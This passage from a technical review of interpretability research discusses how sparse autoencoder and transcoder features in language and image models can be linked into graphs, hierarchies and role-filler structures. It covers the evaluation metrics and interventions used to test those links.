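The transcoder graph runs from features in layer 20 to features in layer 21 and is specific to a chosen piece of text. For an earlier feature a, a later feature b and a transcoder unit k, the evidence on one token is

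(dₐ · rₖ)⁺ × tₖ × (e_b · wₖ)⁺

where dₐ is the direction of the earlier feature, tₖ is the unit's activation and e_b is the direction that activates the later feature. The plus signs mean that negative values become zero. If the three factors are 0.5, 2 and 0.4, the evidence is 0.4, but it counts only if both features are active on that token. The weight of a link is the sum over all units and all tokens in the text. Because negative values drop out, the graph can show one feature supporting another but never suppressing it.

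To label a link, the software collects sentences that support it and sentences in which only one of the two linked features is active. It then proposes a short phrase for the relation, or a cautious default label if the evidence is weak. In one case, a feature labelled "yellow" was linked to one for national parks. The link would have seemed to be about the colour without the supporting sentences, which were mostly about Yellowstone.

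Winnicki and colleagues evaluated the co-occurrence graph by comparing it with the book's own organisation:

| Unit of text | Alignment with chapters | Share of link weight within a chapter | Distance within chapters ÷ distance between chapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 2.005 | 0.870 | 0.828 |
| Paragraph | 2.190 | 0.811 | 0.781 |
| Subchapter | 1.109 | 0.575 | 0.849 |
| Chapter | 0.995 | 0.230 | 0.983 |

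Alignment is a scaled measure of how much the graph's clusters reveal about the chapters, and it can exceed 1. The graph clearly recovers topics when it is built by counting features that appear together in a sentence or paragraph. However, a chapter on breathing repeats words like "lung" and "oxygen", so a graph of the book's words might recover the chapters too. Winnicki and colleagues don't report that comparison. The filter also favoured features concentrated in particular chapters or subchapters, which makes the test easier.

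The evaluation doesn't measure whether the labels on the links are correct. The labels also come from outside the model, much as the prompts and software shaped the crawled graphs. Winnicki and colleagues describe the transcoder links as stronger than correlations, but not as proof of a unique causal structure. That seems fair, since nobody changed a feature to see whether the linked feature also changed.

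### Whether features form a hierarchy

The "kind of" relation seems the easiest to recover from co-activation, because a feature for owls should be active only when a feature for birds is. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a set of requirements. If "tennis racket" is a child of "tennis", the child should be more specific, and the parent should be active whenever the child is. The parent's activation should usually be at least as strong as the child's, and the two should rise together.

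They tested six types of SAE on the internal representations of three image models. For most types, they built the hierarchy from the probability that one feature is active given another. The results for four types on the image model CLIP were:

| Type of SAE | Features in the hierarchy | Features at the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,120 | 80 |
| Nested sets of features | 1,012 | 2 |
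| Nested limits on active features | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| Hierarchy built into the design | 6,137 | 0 |

Most of the hierarchies were shallow, and only SAEs with nested limits produced a deep one. Standard SAEs still grouped related features sensibly. SAEs with a built-in hierarchy had consistent activations, but their child features were no more specific than the parent features, so imposing a tree on the features evidently doesn't ensure that it arranges concepts from general to specific.

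Grandien and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to absorption. In the hard form, a specific feature replaces the general one, as "owl" replaced "bird" in the invented example. They also identify a soft form, in which both are active but the general feature weakens as the specific one strengthens. For instance, the hidden state (1.2, 1.6) equals both 0.6 "bird" + 0.8 "active at night" + 1 "owl" and 0.3 "bird" + 0.4 "active at night" + 1.5 "owl". The SAE can therefore move activity from "bird" to "owl" without losing accuracy, and doing so lowers the penalty.

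Some of the groups followed appearance or wording. One placed angels under birds, presumably because of their wings. Another put swimming pools and billiards under "pool", which Grandien and colleagues trace to CLIP's training on captions. The trends were similar for all three image models, so how the SAEs are trained probably matters more than which image model they are trained on. If so, a shallow hierarchy of features is weak evidence that a model lacks categories. But no one has applied these requirements to SAEs trained on text, where the WordNet studies found their category trees.

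### Concepts that don't fit a single direction

Some concepts have no single direction for an SAE to find. The months, for example, lie on a circle, which takes at least two coordinates to describe. An SAE could represent such a shape with a few features that together span the space containing the whole curve, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture, or with many features that each cover a short stretch of the curve, which they call tiling.

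They trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found a mixture, which they call dilution. Rebuilding a curve well took many more features than the curve has dimensions, and the features overlapped. With calendar years, some features responded to the last digit, so they were active for one year in every ten, while others carried information about the decade. A graph with one node per feature would therefore have a node for years ending in 7 and another for the 1980s, but none for 1987.

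The curves affect what the model does. When the researchers moved a hidden state gradually along the curve from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the answers changed smoothly. Changing a single feature may instead push the hidden state off the curve, which could explain why such edits often work badly.

Tiling also causes trouble for links based on joint activity. Features for neighbouring stretches of a curve may rarely be active on the same token, so their Jaccard similarity can be close to zero although they belong to one concept. To find such groups, Bhalla and colleagues fitted an Ising model, borrowed from physics:

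p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

Here sᵢ is +1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't, and hᵢ accounts for how often it is active overall. Jᵢⱼ is the direct coupling between two features after accounting for the others. A strongly negative coupling means that the features exclude each other, and it also counts as a link. Groups of strongly coupled features recovered temperature, colours and political bias, as well as uncertainty in scientific measurement, which nobody had been looking for. Bhalla and colleagues still call the method a workaround, because many features respond to more than one thing and blur the groups.

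### Reading one relation at a time

The attribute lens of Hernandez and colleagues starts from a relation instead of a list of features. It takes the linear map they estimated for that relation, applies it to the hidden state at every layer and token, and converts each result into a prediction:

most likely object = the top token for Wh + b

This method is the logit lens when W is the identity matrix and there is no offset. With a relation's own map, it shows the answer to one fixed question instead of the likely next token. Hernandez and colleagues applied it to GPT-J as the model processed "Bill Bradley was a". A lens for sports gave basketball, and a lens for universities gave Princeton. Both answers are correct for Bradley, a former senator, although the prompt mentioned neither sports nor universities.

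The lens can also find a fact that the model's output contradicts. Hernandez and colleagues tested GPT-J on 11,891 prompts that state a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then begin the sentence a third time. GPT-J's top answer was correct in 2% of cases. The lens, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the correct answer first in 54% of cases and among the top three in 71%. When the prompt stated the falsehood once and told the model to repeat it exactly, the model was right 3% of the time and the lens was right 63% of the time.

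One could build a typed graph this way by running a lens for each relation on thousands of names and recording the answers as triples. The graph would cover only relations with a good linear map, which excludes the relation between a company and its chief executive. A lens also always has a most likely token, so a lens for sports would return a sport even for someone who never played one. Like a probe, a lens doesn't show that the model uses the answer, and in the distracted prompts the model mostly didn't use it.

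### Sums of fillers and roles

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that hidden states contain more structure than a list of features can show. On their account, a representation pairs each filler, such as a word, with a role, such as being the subject of a sentence. The result is a tensor product representation:

h ≈ W · vec(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

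The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector to get a table, and "vec" means writing out that table as one long vector.

"Ann taught Ben" and "Ben taught Ann" show what this adds. Let Ann be (1, 2) and Ben be (3, 1), and let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the tables are:

| Sentence | First row | Second row |
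|---|---|---|
| Ann taught Ben | (1, 3) | (2, 1) |
| Ben taught Ann | (3, 1) | (1, 2) |

Adding the two names' vectors without roles gives (4, 3) for both sentences. With roles, the two sentences have different tables, and multiplying either table by the subject role returns that sentence's subject. For the first sentence, the result is (1, 2), which is Ann's vector.

Because the formula is explicit, Zhang and McCoy could fit it to a model and check its predictions. They began with small recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences of six numbers. When they replaced a network's hidden state with the one from the formula, the output was correct 99.97% of the time.

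They then used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. The formula explained over 90% of the variation in three models built to represent sentences. It explained over 60% of the variation in the hidden state at the full stop in three language models, Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B.

Zhang and McCoy used the same fitted formula to derive probes, analogies and SAEs that performed about as well as the usual versions. They also repeated an activation patching experiment that changed the subject of a sentence, using the formula to calculate the difference between the two hidden states. The effects correlated with those of ordinary patching at 0.9998 or higher in all three language models. This means the models use the part of the hidden state that the formula captures.

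In an exploratory test, the formula predicted a pairing of word and position that was missing from its training data. A simpler sum, with an unrelated vector for every word in every position, couldn't do this, though it might fit such short sentences equally well. This suggests another source of links between features. "Actor as subject" and "actor as object" are separate features in the SAEs derived from the formula, and the formula shows that they share a filler.

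These roles give a sentence a direction, which a list of concepts lacks. However, the researchers supplied the roles themselves and used one fixed sentence pattern. The test also covers facts the model has just read, so it doesn't show that the weights store facts in the same format.

### Testing a feature graph by intervention

To test a link from one feature to another, researchers would need to remove the first feature and check that the second's activation falls, then strengthen the first and check that the second's activation rises. If the link is supposed to represent a fact, the model's answers should change to match. Unlinked features should stay roughly the same.

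This step is still necessary after a feature has been matched to a concept. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a 2026 audit of SAEs in a toy model, explains that a feature can point in exactly the right direction and still stay inactive when its concept is present. Measures that ignore sign also give a feature and its exact opposite the same score, although adding them to a hidden state has opposite effects.

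The intervention also needs controls. SAEs never rebuild a hidden state perfectly, so replacing the state with the SAE's version can affect the answer even when no features are removed. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) sets the chosen features to zero, adds back the part of the state that the SAE missed, and compares the result with the effect of removing other features of similar frequency and strength. Removing features associated with learning from examples in the prompt reduced accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and SAE type.

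*When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) introduces an SAE that learns a graph of its features during training. Like that experiment, its reported interventions test features, not the links between them. For 21 of 26 concepts, adding and removing the concept's features both had stronger effects with the new design. Learning links may therefore produce better features, but this result doesn't show whether the links are right.

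In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) come closer to testing a graph. They learned directed links between SAE features in GPT-2 Medium on three sets of reasoning questions, then measured whether interventions guided by the graph had larger effects than random ones. The graph scored 5.65 on this measure, compared with 3.38 for a method that traces causal effects, 2.48 for ranking features without links and 1.03 for a random baseline. The links evidently help find the most influential features, but a graph could do that and score well even if many of its links were wrong.

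Deng and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that groups of features correspond to parts of a fact. In Gemma 2 2B, they linked features in neighbouring layers whose activations had a correlation above 0.9 across the tokens of a prompt. After removing features that were active in too many contexts, they were left with separate groups, including one for China and one for capital cities. They then suppressed one group, strengthened another and checked whether the answer changed as expected. For a question about China's capital, replacing the China group with the Nigeria group should give "Abuja", and replacing the capital group with the language group should give "Chinese". The success rates were:

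| Task | Change the country or word | Change the relation | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The model answered all the original questions correctly, so the low scores for verbs reflect a failure of the groups or the edits. For countries, the results are good evidence that the model represents the subject and the relation separately enough to recombine them. But the test covered only ten countries and three relations. Those relations have different types of answer (capitals, currencies and languages), so the test doesn't include a case like Canberra and Sydney, where two relations lead to different cities.

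Deng and colleagues also tested whole groups of features rather than the links within them, which they inferred from correlations. Their interventions show that the China group and the capital group together lead to "Beijing", but not where the model stores the connection. It could be a separate entry in an MLP layer or already part of the China features.
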